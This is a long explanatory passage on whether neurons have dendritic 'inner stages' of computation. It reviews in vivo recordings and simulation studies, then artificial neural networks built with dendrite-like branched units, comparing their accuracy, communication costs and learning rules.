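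Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) describes neurons as working mainly like simple switches, with up to 90% of a neuron's activity coming from interactions with one input at a time. This can be true even if a single neuron is capable of complex computation. Suppose a cell computes exclusive-or on two inputs, and the second input is on only 10% of the time. Whenever the second input is off, the output equals the first input. The first input therefore predicts the cell's output correctly 90% of the time, although no point neuron could compute the cell's full function.

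The same example shows how a cell's more complicated abilities could matter very little in practice. If the second input were on only once a day, replacing the cell with a simple switch would hardly change the network's behaviour, so only measurements in working brains can settle how often cells use their inner stages. Recordings in living animals that Scientific American reported in August 2026 suggest that dendrites process information separately from the soma.

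## What recordings show inside the dendrites of living animals

In most recordings from living animals, the dendrites and soma are active at the same times. In some recent recordings, activity in certain branches temporarily differs from the soma's. Both results are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Spikes that travel backwards

When a pyramidal cell fires, the spike also travels back into the dendrites. If a dendrite and the soma are active together, the dendrite may have made the soma fire, the soma's spike may have spread into the dendrite, or both may have responded to the same input.

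Precise timing can help separate these cases. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, used pulses of light to make layer 2/3 cells in the mouse cortex fire, and measured when each spike peaked in the dendrites. The delay was about 1.5 milliseconds at 50 micrometres from the soma and 4 milliseconds at 280 micrometres.

They could measure such short delays because they used a fluorescent sensor that follows voltage. Most earlier studies used sensors for calcium, which flows into a cell when it is electrically active. Calcium signals are too slow to show the order of two events only a millisecond or two apart. They can also exaggerate differences between branches, because a slight difference in voltage can produce a large difference in calcium, and calcium spreads along a dendrite far more slowly than voltage.

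### Close coupling between dendrites and soma

The best-known evidence for close coupling comes from Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues at MIT (2019). In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, they imaged calcium almost simultaneously in the soma and the long upper dendrite of layer 5 cells in the visual cortex of mice that ran on a treadmill or watched a movie. According to the McGovern Institute's *Antenna-like inputs unexpectedly active in neural computation*, the dendrites were active most of the time that the soma was, although some neuroscientists had expected them to be active only rarely. The correlation between soma and dendrite stayed high at every level of activity, and neither visual stimuli nor running changed it.

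Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues at MIT concluded that dendrites regularly take part in the cell's computation, although the dendrites' activity matched the soma's. The conclusion rests on a second experiment, in which they recorded voltage and calcium together in brain slices. The dendritic calcium signal appeared when the dendrite generated its own spike. Either strong input to the dendrite or a rapid burst of spikes from the soma could trigger this. The signal is therefore good evidence that the dendrite responded nonlinearly, but it does not show where the activity started.

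Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, also followed the signal into the tuft, the thin outermost branches of the same type of cell. Activity in the tuft was widespread and highly correlated with activity in the soma, but events became less frequent with distance from the soma. Their slice recordings suggest that spikes at a low rate fade as they travel toward the tuft, while rapid bursts reach it.

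A cell can have an inner stage even when its branches and soma are closely coupled. Suppose that a branch spikes only when at least four of its synapses are active together, and that the soma fires whenever the branch spikes and at no other time. Their activity then matches perfectly, even though the threshold of four is in the branch. The cell's output therefore preserves the information about whether the branch spiked. A branch can also be active alone without affecting the output, in which case the output carries no information about that activity.

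Wong-Campos and colleagues found events of this second kind. They recorded three to five upper dendrites of a cell at once, first under anaesthesia and then while the mouse was quietly awake.

| Measurement | Anaesthetised | Awake |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between branches more than 300 micrometres apart, below the firing threshold | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Correlation expected if the branches were identical, given the noise | 0.94 | 0.85 |
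| Spikes from the soma that appeared in the dendrites, per minute | 2.8 | 77 |
| Brief events in a single branch, per minute | 0.67 | 3.25 |

The single-branch events never triggered a spike at the soma. Wong-Campos and colleagues conclude that the upper dendrites work largely as one electrical compartment. In awake mice, however, the branches may differ more than this suggests. Dividing 0.50 by 0.85 gives a rough noise-corrected correlation of 0.59, so distant branches shared only about a third of their variation.

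The branches also seem able to act more independently than they did in these recordings. When the researchers shone light on one branch, the voltage changed mainly in that branch, so the correlation between branches probably comes mostly from shared input rather than from voltage spreading between them. The mice were not performing a task, and one that sends different signals to different branches might produce more independent activity. Coupling also depends on brain state. Wong-Campos and colleagues cite calcium recordings in which the upper dendrites of layer 2/3 cells became less coupled to the soma during REM sleep.

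In these recordings, the dendrites' own spikes seemed to matter less for determining when the cell fired than for controlling how far its spikes travelled back into the dendrites. The first spike of a burst reached the outer dendrites at about half the size of later ones. Spikes that travel back influence which synapses become stronger, so this filtering could make bursts more effective than single spikes for learning. The filtering would then affect the cell's future outputs even if it did not affect the current one.

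### Dendritic spikes and visual selectivity

Earlier recordings from the visual cortex suggest that dendrites play a larger role in the cell's immediate output. Many cells there respond best to edges at a particular angle. Smith, Smith and colleagues attached glass electrodes to the dendrites of such cells in lightly anaesthetised and awake mice for *Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo* (2013). According to the summary in *Synaptic input patterns triggering local dendritic spikes in vivo* (Goetz, Groen and colleagues, 2015), the dendrites produced rapid spikes when the mouse saw edges at the cell's preferred angle but not at other angles.

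A small calculation shows how this could sharpen the cell's response. Suppose the preferred angle activates six synapses on a branch, another angle activates three, and each synapse adds 1 to the branch's signal. Without dendritic spikes, the signals are 6 and 3, a ratio of two to one. If five or more active synapses trigger a spike that adds another 6, the signals become 12 and 3, a ratio of four to one.

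Smith and colleagues also tried two interventions, and both made the voltage at the soma less selective for angle. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it suggests that the soma's selectivity depends on what happens in the dendrites. A later review, *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?*, identifies the dendritic events as NMDA spikes.

It is less certain where the fast spikes began. The 2013 study compared dendritic voltage with calcium at the soma and used the statistics of the events to argue that the spikes began in the dendrites, but it did not record voltage in both places at once. When Wong-Campos and colleagues recorded both while puffing air at the whiskers, the fast dendritic spikes almost always began at the soma. They also saw a slower rise in voltage across the dendrites, possibly an NMDA spike, which may have helped drive the cell's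 bursts. The two studies examined different parts of the cortex with different methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A slow dendritic event could sharpen selectivity even if every fast spike came from the soma.

Dendrites can affect behaviour as well. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* describes an experiment by Takahashi and colleagues in which mice reported weak touches to their whiskers. Changing activity in the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells changed how often the mice detected a touch, and increasing it with light also made them report touches that had not happened. The researchers manipulated the upper dendrites as a group, so the experiment does not show that individual branches compute different things.

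### Place cells when the reward or the surroundings change

The strongest claim for independent dendrites comes from the hippocampus, where neurons called place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location. In *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Noguchi, Terada and colleagues (2026) imaged voltage in the dendrites and somas of place cells in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, while mice moved through virtual environments and received water at certain locations.

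In familiar environments, dendritic activity generally matched that of the soma. When the researchers moved the reward, the soma adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern of activity. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, adds that dendrites close to the soma changed faster than distant ones. In an entirely new environment, though, distant dendrites adopted a new pattern first, and the soma and the dendrites near it adopted it after repeated exploration.

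The patterns also continued after the task, while the mice rested. During sharp-wave ripples, which are brief synchronised bursts of activity in the hippocampus, dendrites that had been active at the same locations remained coordinated. Similar replay at the soma is associated with memory consolidation. In AZoLifeSciences' *Individual Brain Cells Store Long-Term Memories Utilizing Independent Dendrites* (2026), the study's senior author, Attila Losonczy, takes the coordination to mean that dendrites help with consolidation too, though the recordings don't show that memories depend on it.

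Scientific American calls the study the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites compute independently. *Functional architecture of intracellular oscillations in hippocampal dendrites* (2024) had already recorded voltage in the dendrites of awake mice, in the neighbouring region CA1. The new study adds evidence that the soma and dendrites can adapt to a change at different times, and that the order depends on what changed.

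A month later, calcium recordings from the same type of cell gave a more modest picture. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, imaged 34 active cells in 15 mice running through virtual corridors for water. Dendrites were mostly active together with the soma. The sizes of their calcium events correlated closely with those in the soma within about 100 micrometres of it, but less closely farther out.

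Some fast events were much larger in a dendrite than at the soma, which suggests that they started in the dendrite. The soma was often more active for a while afterwards, but not at any particular location. Slower events that spread through the whole cell contributed to its preference for a location, but only occasionally created a new preference. These results are consistent with those of Noguchi and colleagues, who also found close matching in familiar environments and saw the clearest differences after a change. But they suggest that a CA3 cell's dendrites do not normally have their own pattern of activity.

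### Could the network explain the difference?

Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist not involved in the study by Noguchi and colleagues, objected in Mesa's article that what looks like computation in one CA3 cell's dendrites could come from the surrounding network, since CA3 cells send many signals to one another.

Suppose a distant branch receives input from ten other cells that have already learned a new environment, and adds their signals linearly. The branch's voltage will follow the new pattern immediately, while the soma continues to follow older, stronger inputs near the cell body. If the synapses from the ten cells gradually strengthen, the soma will eventually adopt the new pattern too. The dendrite would then change before the soma, even though the branch had only passed on its input. Input from cells that still represent the old reward location could explain the opposite case,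 in which dendrites change after the soma.

The timing results are therefore better evidence that the neuron discards detail than that it has an inner stage of computation. During the transition, recordings from the soma alone do not show what the distant branch receives. Evidence for an inner stage would have to show that the branch transforms its inputs nonlinearly and that the result affects the soma.

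Mesa describes unpublished simulations by Eilif Muller's group that suggest a local mechanism that would let a distant dendritic branch learn a new environment before the soma responds to it. In a simulated piece of rat cortex, synapses near the soma strengthened only after dozens of precisely timed pairings with the cell's own spikes. Distant synapses could strengthen without any somatic spike if enough of them were active together. Whether CA3 cells in living mice learn this way is unknown.

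### Small signals that affect when a cell fires

Activity in the dendrites could match activity in the soma nearly all the time, and the dendrites could still have a large effect on the soma's output. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, show how in a simulated CA1 pyramidal cell. They gave the cell 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs, with the activity expected in an animal running around a circular track. They placed 240 of the excitatory inputs in clusters, with each cluster on a single branch.

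They then fitted simpler models to the voltage at the soma, dividing the cell into subunits that each combine some of the inputs and apply a nonlinear function. A model with two layers of subunits explained 96% of the variation in voltage, and giving the subunits their own dynamics raised this to 98%. But all the models did worst close to the firing threshold, where they failed to predict spikelets, the small bumps in the soma's voltage that are left of a dendritic sodium spike when it reaches the soma.

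To study the spikelets separately, Kim and colleagues ran the simulation again with the dendrites' sodium channels blocked and subtracted the result:

v_Na = v_soma − v_noNa

Here v_soma is the voltage in the full simulation, v_noNa is the voltage without dendritic sodium channels, and v_Na is the part due to those channels. The two parts needed different models. For v_noNa, a single subunit with one fixed nonlinearity did nearly as well as several. For v_Na, several subunits did about 30% better than one, and giving them their own dynamics more than doubled the performance. A fixed threshold stays on for as long as the input is strong, whereas a subunit with dynamics can respond briefly and switch off, as a sodium spike does. The result is roughly

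v_soma ≈ F(all inputs) + Σ_k D_k(inputs in cluster k)

where F is one nonlinear function for the entire cell and D_k is the brief response of the branch that holds cluster k. A clustered input contributes to both terms, which is why Kim and colleagues call the two architectures parallel. The first term resembles a point neuron, while the second has a separate inner stage for each cluster.

Spikelets were small but strongly affected when the cell fired. Including them in the soma's voltage made spike times much easier to predict. A measure based on the same curve as Beniaguev's AUC did not show this improvement, because the many moments without a spike dominated it. A correlation over a long recording could similarly be high without capturing the few dendritic events that matter.

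However, this depends on the clusters, which let the simulated dendrites spike. The single-branch events that Wong-Campos and colleagues recorded in living layer 2/3 cells triggered no somatic spikes. The simulation shows that small dendritic events can control spike timing, but not how often they do so in an animal.

### Nonlinear dendrites as decoders of spikes

A branch may also need a nonlinear response just to receive a simple message accurately. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2015), in *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits*, start from the fact that a neuron's voltage varies continuously, but other cells receive only its spikes. Suppose that a cell should compute some function f(u) of the voltages u of its upstream cells. It has only their spikes s, so the response with the smallest average squared error is the expected value

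g(s) = ∫ f(u) P(u|s) du

P(u|s), the probability of the voltages given the spikes, depends by Bayes' rule on how the upstream cells behave together. When f is linear, the cell can add up the upstream cells' separate contributions if those cells are independent, but it generally needs a nonlinear response if they are correlated.

In one example, three upstream cells are either all in a high state, at 10 millivolts, or all in a low state, at 0 millivolts. The high state occurs 10% of the time. In a short interval, each cell fires with probability 0.5 in the high state and 0.05 in the low state. The receiving cell should signal their average voltage.

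| Number of upstream cells that fired | Probability of the high state | Best response (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 9.9 |

The first spike could easily have occurred by chance, so it raises the best response by only about 2 millivolts. The second makes the high state likely and adds about 6, while the third adds little more than 1. If each cell had its own independent state, every spike would add the same amount, about 1.6 millivolts.

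Ujfalussy and colleagues tested the theory on two types of pyramidal cell. They estimated the activity of the upstream cells from recordings in living animals and used it to calculate the best response. They then compared this with how dendrites in brain slices responded when the researchers released glutamate at chosen synapses. The predictions were accurate, and the dendrites needed NMDA receptors to come close to the best response. This supports the idea that dendrites are suited to the inputs they normally receive, though the test did not involve dendrites in behaving animals.

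On this account, a neuron could have many nonlinear branches and still compute something as simple as an average. The branches would be real inner stages, but they would serve to recover information that the upstream spikes convey poorly. Finding nonlinear dendrites in a living animal therefore doesn't by itself show that the cell computes a complicated function like those in the single-cell simulations.

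### Separating computation from inherited input

Comparing a dendrite with the soma can't answer Girardeau's objection, because it doesn't measure the input the dendrite received. *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making* estimated how much of the calcium in dendrites came from spikes travelling back from the soma and subtracted it. Some activity at individual synapses remained that did not depend on the soma, but this could simply reflect input from other cells.

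A better test would record a branch's inputs along with its response. Suppose each of two inputs alone raises the branch's voltage by 1 millivolt. If the branch only adds its inputs, the two together should raise it by 2 millivolts. A rise of 5 would be evidence of a nonlinear step, whatever the surrounding network was doing. The test would need many repetitions and a way to rule out inputs that the recording missed.

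Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026) made part of this measurement in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*. In mice that licked in one of several directions on cue, they imaged glutamate at the synapses and calcium in the tuft dendrites of layer 5 cells. Synaptic activity rose for hundreds of milliseconds before and around a dendritic spike, and the rise was highly specific to the dendrite that spiked. Differences between branches therefore come at least partly from their inputs. The branches may also compute locally, since the spike itself is a nonlinear response to those inputs.

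Another approach is to change one cell and leave its network alone. O'Hare and colleagues (2022) deleted the gene *Pdzd8* in single CA1 cells of adult mice, which increased the release of calcium from stores inside the cells. The locations where the upper dendrites responded most strongly then became more similar to the soma's, and the cells' preferred locations changed less over time. Changes in the network are unlikely to explain these results, because the deletion affected only single cells. The dendritic result calls for some caution because the deletion altered calcium, which the researchers also imaged. The greater stability of the cells' responses is better evidence that processes inside the dendrites affect the output.

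For CA3, the most direct experiment would suppress local spikes in a distant branch, without blocking its inputs, while a mouse explores a new environment. If the soma still switched to the new pattern at the usual time, the branch's early change would probably have been inherited from its inputs and unnecessary for the soma's switch. If the soma switched later or not at all, the branch's own response would be part of how the cell learns.

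## Artificial units built with dendrite-like inner stages

In an artificial network, researchers can give a unit nonlinear branches, train it, and compare it with ordinary neurons that have the same resources. The simplest dendritic unit is

h = Σ_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

where x is the list of inputs, w_j and b_j are the weights and bias of branch j, σ is the activation function, and the sum runs over K branches. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, use this formula, which is close to the two-layer model of a pyramidal cell but has no further nonlinearity at the soma.

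Each branch does what an ordinary neuron does, so a dendritic unit with K branches computes the sum of the activations of K ordinary neurons with the same inputs. Four neurons with activations 3, 0, 1 and 2 send four numbers to the next layer, whereas a dendritic unit with those branch values sends only their sum, 6. It would also send 6 if the values were 0, 6, 0 and 0. Under the wiring rule, the branch values are internal, and here the designer made them so deliberately. The exclusive-or unit with two rectifier branches is the case K = 2.

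The study's preprint, *Mitigating Communication Costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), proves that the sum carries less information than the branch values together, unless all of those values can be recovered from the sum.

Adding the branches with equal weight also limits what one unit can compute. If the branches are rectifiers, the unit's output for an input midway between two others is never above the average of its outputs for those two. The unit therefore can't respond to moderate input but not to weak or strong input, as a branch can in the simulations of human dendrites. A later layer can still produce such a response by subtracting one unit's output from another's.

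### Equal numbers of units or equal numbers of weights

A dendritic unit with K branches has K times as many weights as a neuron with the same inputs. Swapping every neuron for a dendritic unit enlarges the network, and larger networks usually perform better whatever their units look like. Wu and colleagues keep the number of weights constant by using fewer units. A layer of D neurons that each read D inputs has D² weights. A layer of N dendritic units that each read N inputs through K branches has K·N² weights. The two numbers are equal when

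N = D/√K

For D = 8 and K = 4, N is 4. The dendritic layer then has 4 units × 4 branches × 4 inputs = 64 weights, the same number as the ordinary 8 × 8 layer. It computes 16 branch values and passes on 4 numbers, while the ordinary layer computes 8 numbers and passes on all of them.

The preprint's speech-recognition results depend strongly on what is held constant. This table gives the numbers of units and weights relative to the ordinary network in the last row, with the number of weights calculated from the formula K·N².

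| Branches per unit | Units per layer | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 15.39 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 10.49 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 1 | 8.23 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 7.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.72 |

The first three networks have the same number of units, and adding branches cuts the error almost in half. The last three have the same number of weights, and the one without branches has the lowest error. Branches therefore give no advantage in accuracy at equal size, and the first three rows alone overstate their benefit. Branches do let each layer pass on a quarter as many numbers, but the error rises by about half a point. In networks with four times as many weights, the increase is smaller, with errors of 6.69 for one branch, 6.69 for four and 6.89 for sixteen.

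### One neuron as a tree of branches

Claims about the power of dendritic units often rest on comparisons with much smaller models. Jones and Kording (2020) modelled a single neuron as a binary tree in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*. For a 1,024-pixel image, 512 nodes each read two pixels, 256 nodes each read two of those results, and so on down to one output. Every node before the output applies a leaky rectifier. Each pixel enters a tree only once, so they also tested neurons made of up to 32 trees that all read the same image.

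The tasks came from seven standard image collections, including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In each, the neuron had to tell apart the two classes that a linear classifier separated least accurately, such as 3 and 5. Jones and Kording compared the trees with a linear classifier, which stands in for a point neuron, and with ordinary networks that had one hidden layer and nearly the same number of parameters as the trees. For 1,024 pixels, one tree has 2,047 parameters and a network with two hidden neurons has 2,050. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing gives about 50.

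| Images | Linear classifier | One tree | Two hidden neurons | 32 trees | 64 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87.5 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 67.5 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Letters (EMNIST) | 58.2 | 85.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 67.9 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 90.9 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 56.5 |
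| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.9 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 83.6 | 82.2 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 90.7 |

One tree beat the linear classifier on every collection except the postal digits. But two ordinary hidden neurons with the same number of parameters clearly beat the tree on five of the seven collections, with no clear difference on the other two. With 32 trees, the neuron caught up on three collections and moved slightly ahead on the photographs, although its accuracy there was only 57.8%. The experiment therefore shows that a neuron with branches can do more than one without them, but not that arranging a given number of parameters as a dendrite makes them more useful.

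For a 1,024-pixel image, this "single neuron" with 32 trees contains more than 32,000 nodes, each of which would count as a neuron in an ordinary network diagram.

### The same accuracy with a quarter of the channels

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The units here are the network's channels. With 4, 16 and 64 branches per unit, the network had a half, a quarter and an eighth of its usual number of channels, respectively. The total number of parameters hardly changed, from 11.7 million in the standard network to 11.5 million with 64 branches.

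Accuracy stayed about the same with half or a quarter of the channels, but not with an eighth. The limit seems to depend on how many channels remain, not on how many branches each unit has. Wu and colleagues report the same threshold for networks with four and sixteen times as many weights, in which even units with 64 branches leave at least a quarter of the standard number of channels.

Wu and colleagues also tried the idea on a small image transformer, whose layers normally have several times as many neurons as inputs. They replaced these neurons with dendritic units, so that the layer never passed on more numbers than it received, and kept the number of weights the same. If the original layer expands L inputs to s·L neurons, it has 2s·L² weights. L dendritic units with 2s − 1 branches have (2s − 1)·L² weights, and the next step has another L², for the same total. Accuracy on ImageNet fell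 from 80.9% to 80.6%, while the largest set of activations that the block had to move shrank to a third.

Wu and colleagues don't fully understand why so little is lost, but they suggest that summing branches acts as a low-rank approximation of a large weight matrix. In the example with 4 units of 4 branches, suppose the next layer also has 16 branches. Connecting every branch value separately to each of those branches would take 16 × 16 = 256 weights. Connecting the 4 sums instead takes only 4 × 16 = 64, and the four branches of a unit share the same weight into any given branch of the next layer. This works well if the next layer needs only a few combinations of the branch values and training can shape the branches so that their sums provide those combinations.

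### Why sending fewer numbers matters

On modern hardware, moving a number can take far more energy than computing with it. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. They conclude that nonlinear branches mainly help by reducing the energy used for communication, and that learning capacity is about the same as that of point neurons with the same number of weights. The inner stage saves energy because branch values are used inside the unit and don't have to be sent elsewhere.

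The preprint includes measurements on a graphics processor. In theory, traffic to main memory should be proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of branches per unit, so 16 branches should reduce it to a quarter. Layers with 4,096 inputs and outputs came close to this. Layers with 1,024 saved less because their data already fitted into the processor's fast local memory. Large layers ran considerably faster than ordinary ones, but small layers with 64 branches per unit ran more slowly, probably because the processor had many more activation functions to compute.

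The dendritic layer can still save memory during training. The usual training method has to store information about every branch, but for a rectifier this takes only one bit, which records whether the branch was on or off. In the small example with 16-bit numbers, the dendritic layer stores 4 × 16 bits for its outputs and 16 bits for its branches, or 80 bits in total, compared with 8 × 16 = 128 bits for the ordinary layer. These figures are calculated, and smoother activation functions would need somewhat more memory.

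Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which several subnetworks process an input and the model combines their results, sometimes across different machines. Wu and colleagues ask whether dendritic layers could do something similar more efficiently, but they tested only image and speech networks. Their image transformer results suggest the idea can work in the right kind of layer, but give little indication of whether a loss of 0.3 points would shrink or grow in a model thousands of times larger.

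### Sparse wiring as a rival explanation

A 2025 *Nature Communications* study by Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi seems to contradict the conclusion about capacity. In *Dendrites as nature's blueprint for a more efficient AI*, Chavlis says their network imitates dendrites and the way they sample their inputs. It classified images at least as well as ordinary networks, used fewer parameters and was more robust. Chavlis attributes the efficiency to nodes that respond to several classes of image, whereas nodes in the ordinary networks specialised in one.

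Poirazi also co-wrote the study by Wu and colleagues, which treats the two results as compatible. Chavlis and Poirazi emphasise the benefits of the network's architecture and input sampling, and did not separate the effect of few connections from the effect of nonlinear branches.

A neuron that reads 100 inputs has 100 weights and one nonlinear step. Ten dendritic branches that each read ten of those inputs also have 100 weights in total, but they have ten nonlinear steps. So do ten separate neurons that each read ten inputs. If the dendritic unit outperforms the single neuron, the sparse wiring may be the reason, and only a comparison with the ten small neurons can show what the dendrite adds.

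Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison by removing 85% of the weights from both versions of ResNet-18 during training. Both became less accurate, but at equal numbers of weights their accuracy still differed little as long as the dendritic version kept more than about a quarter of the channels. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra capacity in earlier studies came mostly from sparse connections and from less redundancy among small branches. The experiment supports this explanation of Chavlis and Poirazi's results but does not test their design directly, because the pruning removed the weakest weights wherever they were instead of assigning each branch its own selection of inputs.

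### Branches, depth and noise at matched resources

Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, compared many more arrangements. Each of their units is a tree of compartments. A compartment reads a limited number of excitatory and inhibitory inputs, adds the results from branches further out, and applies a bounded activation function. In one version, inhibition simply subtracts. In the other, called shunting, it divides:

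u = (E + C) / (1 + E + I + G)

E and I are the compartment's total excitation and inhibition, C is the input from the outer branches, and G is the strength of the connections to those branches. For an outermost compartment, C and G are zero. If E = 3 there, raising I from 0 to 2 lowers u from 0.75 to 0.5. Subtracting I from E instead would lower the value from 3 to 1.

One experiment gave every unit 120 compartments and changed only how many levels they formed, keeping the numbers of connections and trainable parameters the same. On clean CIFAR-10 images, trees with four levels were no better than units whose 120 branches all led straight to the soma, and with subtraction they were clearly worse. The deeper trees were not more accurate after training, even though a deeper tree can compute a more complicated function, as the studies of simulated cortical cells found. Restricting each branch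 to a small region of the image did help, which fits the view that the choice of inputs accounts for much of the benefit in other dendritic networks.

Safaai and colleagues also compared trees with unbranched units that had the same number of active connections. Trees did better when the network had few units and few connections. In networks of 64 units, trees kept a small advantage on clean images in three of four comparisons, but the unbranched units were substantially more accurate in all four under strong noise.

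A likely reason is that a small branch averages few inputs before it applies its nonlinearity, so it passes on more noise. When Safaai and colleagues spread 6,000 connections per unit over 2 compartments instead of 120, accuracy under noise rose by 13.9 percentage points for shunting units, with only a slight loss on clean images. The robustness of dendritic networks therefore depends on how many inputs each branch pools, how it combines them and what corrupts the image.

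The trees also needed far more memory during training, because most of them learned which connections to keep. A network of 64 trees stored 47.2 million parameters during training but used only 384,000 connections afterwards. The corresponding network without branches stored about 396,000 parameters during training, so the comparison matched the number of connections left after training but not the resources used to train the networks.

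The same problem affects the largest test, in which Safaai and colleagues replaced two layers of AlexNet, an older image network, with 4,096 small shunting trees. With about 1.4 million parameters left after training, the trees were 1.3 percentage points more accurate than sparse ordinary layers that also learned their connections, but the ordinary layers had a smaller set of possible connections. Pruning AlexNet's original layers gave about the same accuracy as the trees, although this method had the advantage of starting with trained weights.

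More realistic branches are much harder to train at this scale. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation* describes networks of detailed model neurons that learned MNIST and CIFAR-10. A single pass through the ImageNet photographs would take an estimated month on one graphics processor.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much the outer branches contribute. In four-level trees with comparable accuracy, Safaai and colleagues replaced the output of every outermost branch with its average over the training images, which removed the branches' information about the particular image. Accuracy fell by 26.1 percentage points in the shunting trees and by 1.2 points in the subtracting ones.

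### Switching between tasks

Training a network on a new task often makes it lose earlier skills, because the training changes weights that those skills relied on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022), Iyer and colleagues used units with active dendrites to learn several tasks. Wu and colleagues note that this work concentrated on shallow networks.

*Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) uses a model by Wybo and colleagues to describe how dendrites could help with learning several tasks. In the model, a neuron's main inputs arrive near the soma, while signals from elsewhere in the network arrive on its dendrites and change the slope and threshold of its response. The model learned several tasks by adjusting only the weights onto the dendrites.

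Suppose the main inputs add up to 3 and the neuron outputs max(0, 3s − t), where s is the slope and t is the threshold. If the dendritic signal for one task sets s = 1 and t = 1, the output is 2. If the signal for another task raises t to 4, the output is 0. Learning the second task need not disturb the first, because the weights that produce the sum of 3 do not change.

An extra input that identifies the task could change an ordinary neuron's threshold in the same way, since the weight on that input acts as a separate bias for each task. A fair test of dendrites would therefore give the ordinary network the same information about the current task as the dendritic network. Changing the slope, however, requires a multiplication that a gated neuron has and an ordinary neuron lacks.

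Safaai and colleagues trained networks to name handwritten characters, with a cue that shifted the correct answer by up to 31 places in the list of characters. The same image could therefore have 32 different answers. On images with noise and varying brightness, shunting trees beat subtracting trees by 3.3 percentage points, and also beat an ordinary network with about as many parameters after training. This is evidence that dendritic units can help when the correct response depends on context, but it does not show that they prevent forgetting, because the networks learned all 32 mappings together.

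Safaai and colleagues also tested whether the inhibitory signals determined the answer by presenting one cue while giving the second layer the inhibition for the next cue. The subtracting trees then gave the next cue's answer in 15.0% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the shunting trees. The shunting network, which was the more accurate of the two, relied less on inhibition to select its response.

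### Learning from signals inside the neuron

Dendrites may have another advantage that comparisons of accuracy don't measure. Wu and colleagues and Safaai and colleagues trained their networks with backpropagation, which works backwards through every later layer to calculate how each weight affects the final error. A synapse in the brain has no obvious access to that information.

von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, accept that networks of point neurons can reproduce what dendrites compute. They argue that dendrites are necessary for a different reason: a neuron with separate compartments can hold several signals at once, and its synapses can use the difference between them as an error. Their simplest example is a rule by Urbanczik and Senn from 2014:

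ΔW ∝ (φ(u) − φ(v*))·r

ΔW is the change in a synapse's strength, and r is the firing rate of the upstream cell. The soma's voltage is u, and v* is the voltage it would have if only the dendrite drove it. The function φ converts a voltage into a firing rate.

Suppose the dendrite alone would make the cell fire 10 times per second, and a separate teaching input to the soma raises this to 15. The difference is 5, so each synapse on the dendrite strengthens in proportion to the activity of its upstream cell, and synapses from silent cells do not change. As the dendrite's drive increases, the difference shrinks. Learning stops when the dendrite alone produces a rate of 15, and the cell then responds correctly without the teaching input.

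A point neuron mixes the teaching input and the ordinary inputs in a single voltage, so it could compare its activity with and without the teacher only at different times. The dendritic unit of Wu and colleagues can't use the rule either, because it adds up the outputs of its branches and has no separate input to the soma. An artificial unit that learns this way would need a different design from one that reduces communication.

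The rule also doesn't specify where the teaching input comes from. Other cells have to compute a suitable signal and deliver it to each cell in the middle of a deep network. Von Hünerbein and colleagues review several proposed circuits for this. Such rules would be most useful on chips that imitate the brain by keeping memory next to computation, since ordinary processors already run backpropagation well.

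Whether real neurons learn in this way depends partly on how much activity in the dendrites can differ from activity in the soma. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite recordings from freely moving animals in which dendrites spiked several times as often as the soma. Most of the other recordings from living animals showed much closer coupling, and the clearest differences appeared when the animal had something new to learn.

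## What the comparison with biological neurons supports

The evidence about cortical cells suggests an argument by analogy:

1. Cortical neurons have inner stages.
2. Researchers modelled artificial neurons on cortical neurons.
3. So artificial neurons probably have inner stages too.

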